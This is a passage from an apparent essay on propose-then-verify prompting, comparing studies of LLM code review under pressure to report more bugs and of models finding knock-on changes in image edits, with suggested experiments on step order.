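The first step of the procedure asks the model to report anything it suspects, and the verifier then has to check those reports. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, measured how much noise this kind of pressure to report can create. They traced 174 bugs in well-known open-source projects back to the code changes that had introduced them, and had models review those changes. One reviewer made a single pass. After its first pass, the other was prompted in further rounds to find bugs it had missed and improve its comments.

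A model judge classified every comment as a report of the known bug, another valid suggestion, or noise. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, with the last two columns rounded to the nearest ten.

| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Other valid suggestions | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 47 | 1,060 | 220 |
| GPT-5.2, pressed for more | 57 | 680 | 380 |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 32 | 650 | 230 |
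| GPT-5-mini, pressed for more | 48 | 670 | 790 |

Pressing GPT-5.2 to find more bugs raised its recall of the known bugs from 27% to 33% but lowered its ratio of useful comments to noise from 5.11 to 1.95. Each additional bug came with about 16 additional noise comments, compared with about 35 for the smaller model, more than half of whose output was noise. Pereira and colleagues think a small model may be unable to resist the suggestion that more bugs must exist.

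GPT-5.2 also made far fewer other valid suggestions under pressure. In the later rounds, it may have replaced minor comments with attempts to find bugs, in which case an instruction meant to widen the search narrowed it slightly. Or it may have removed its weaker comments while revising. GPT-5-mini showed no such drop, so the effect could be specific to GPT-5.2.

This reviewer had no separate verifier, which propose-then-verify uses to remove noise. The results therefore support including one, but they also suggest it will have a lot of work to do. Asking for broad coverage once, as Anthropic recommends, also puts less pressure on a model than repeatedly telling it that it has missed something. After a certain point, more pressure mainly shifts work to the next step.

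### When checking the candidates made no difference

*Mind the Gap* (Gui, 2026), a study of image editing, gives the least encouraging result. It examined whether models notice the knock-on effects of a small change to the text in a picture. Suppose a poster advertises 50% off and shows a price of $50. If someone asks to change the discount to 30%, the price has to change too, though the request doesn't mention it. Four models had to identify such knock-on changes in 461 cases.

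| Help given to the models | Necessary changes identified |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| A request to look for knock-on changes | 62% |
| A general list of 19 types of change | 76% |
| The correct changes for that picture | 94% |

The explicit request to search helped, and the general list helped more. This supports consulting a list at some point, but the answer key used the same 19 types as the list, so the list covered every necessary change. The experiment provides no evidence about changes of any other type.

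Gui then tested whether finding more of the changes led to better plans for editing the picture. Across 60 cases with 100 necessary changes in total, models satisfied 70% of the requirements when they planned directly, 68% when they first searched for knock-on changes, and 99% when they were given the correct changes. When they searched for changes, verified them, and then planned, they satisfied 71%, practically the same as with no search. That run used a related set of 58 cases, so the comparison is only approximate.

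According to Gui, the search failed because it turned up false requirements along with more real ones, and the false ones led to unnecessary edits. Verification should have fixed that but evidently didn't, possibly because the verifier rejected correct candidates too. It removed 31% of the candidates. In the main experiment, 83% of the changes the models proposed in free text were correct. If the candidates were about as good in this run, only about 17% of them were wrong, so the verifier must have removed at least one in six of the correct ones.

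The other reason is that a verifier can't add changes the search missed. In the main experiment, the models found only 62% of the necessary changes, even with a prompt that asked them to look. Judging a change was much easier for them than thinking of it. When Gui mixed one plausible but false change into each set of correct ones, the models rejected 90.5% of the false ones. A team whose reviews miss problems should therefore find out whether the open search proposed them before spending money on a better verifier.

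The search itself may be easy to improve. Gui found that requiring answers in a strict data format lowered recall by about four percentage points, and by nearly nine for GPT-4o. Anthropic recommends a structured report with fixed fields for security findings, which makes them easier to process. The model can still write its candidates freely if they are converted to that format afterwards. Gui also found that explaining why a change was necessary, with the names of objects removed, helped the models more than naming the affected region or the type of change. These explanations were specific to each picture and partly gave the answer away. Even so, it may be worth including the reason in a rule, as in "the children have to be able to get home, so compare every time with the opening hours" instead of just "check times".

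### The order of the steps or the extra computing?

Several of these tests don't control for the extra attempts that propose-then-verify gets. Shin's critic had both an extra pass and a better model, so its success could come from either. The reviewer in *CR-Bench* that found more bugs also had more rounds. Gui's search and verification used more steps than direct planning but gained almost nothing, so extra steps don't guarantee an improvement.

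Comparing the second and third versions of the radiology system comes closest to isolating the benefit of separate verification. Both used the same models and the same shortened reports, and the version with the additional call cost less to run, so extra computing is unlikely to explain its higher precision. In Song's experiment, one review in a new session beat two reviews in the old one. Extra computing can't explain that result either, but the difference in language might explain it.

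These two comparisons bear on whether to separate finding from checking, and on whether the checker should start fresh. Neither varied when the model saw the rules, and none of these studies tested whether an open search finds more unlisted problems when it comes before the list than when it comes after.

A direct test of whether order matters would run an open prompt and a prompt with the rules in both orders on the same documents. The second prompt in each order would include the findings from the first. A third condition would run the two prompts in separate sessions, with no shared findings. For each condition, the experimenter would merge the results, send them to the same verifier, and count the confirmed problems not covered by the rules. If all three conditions did equally well, the order would not matter, and the benefit would come from using the open prompt at all.

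The effect of the filter is easier to measure because it doesn't require another search. A team could filter one saved set of candidates twice, once by evidence alone and once by evidence plus a matching rule. The real problems that appear only in the first result are the ones that requiring a matching rule would remove.
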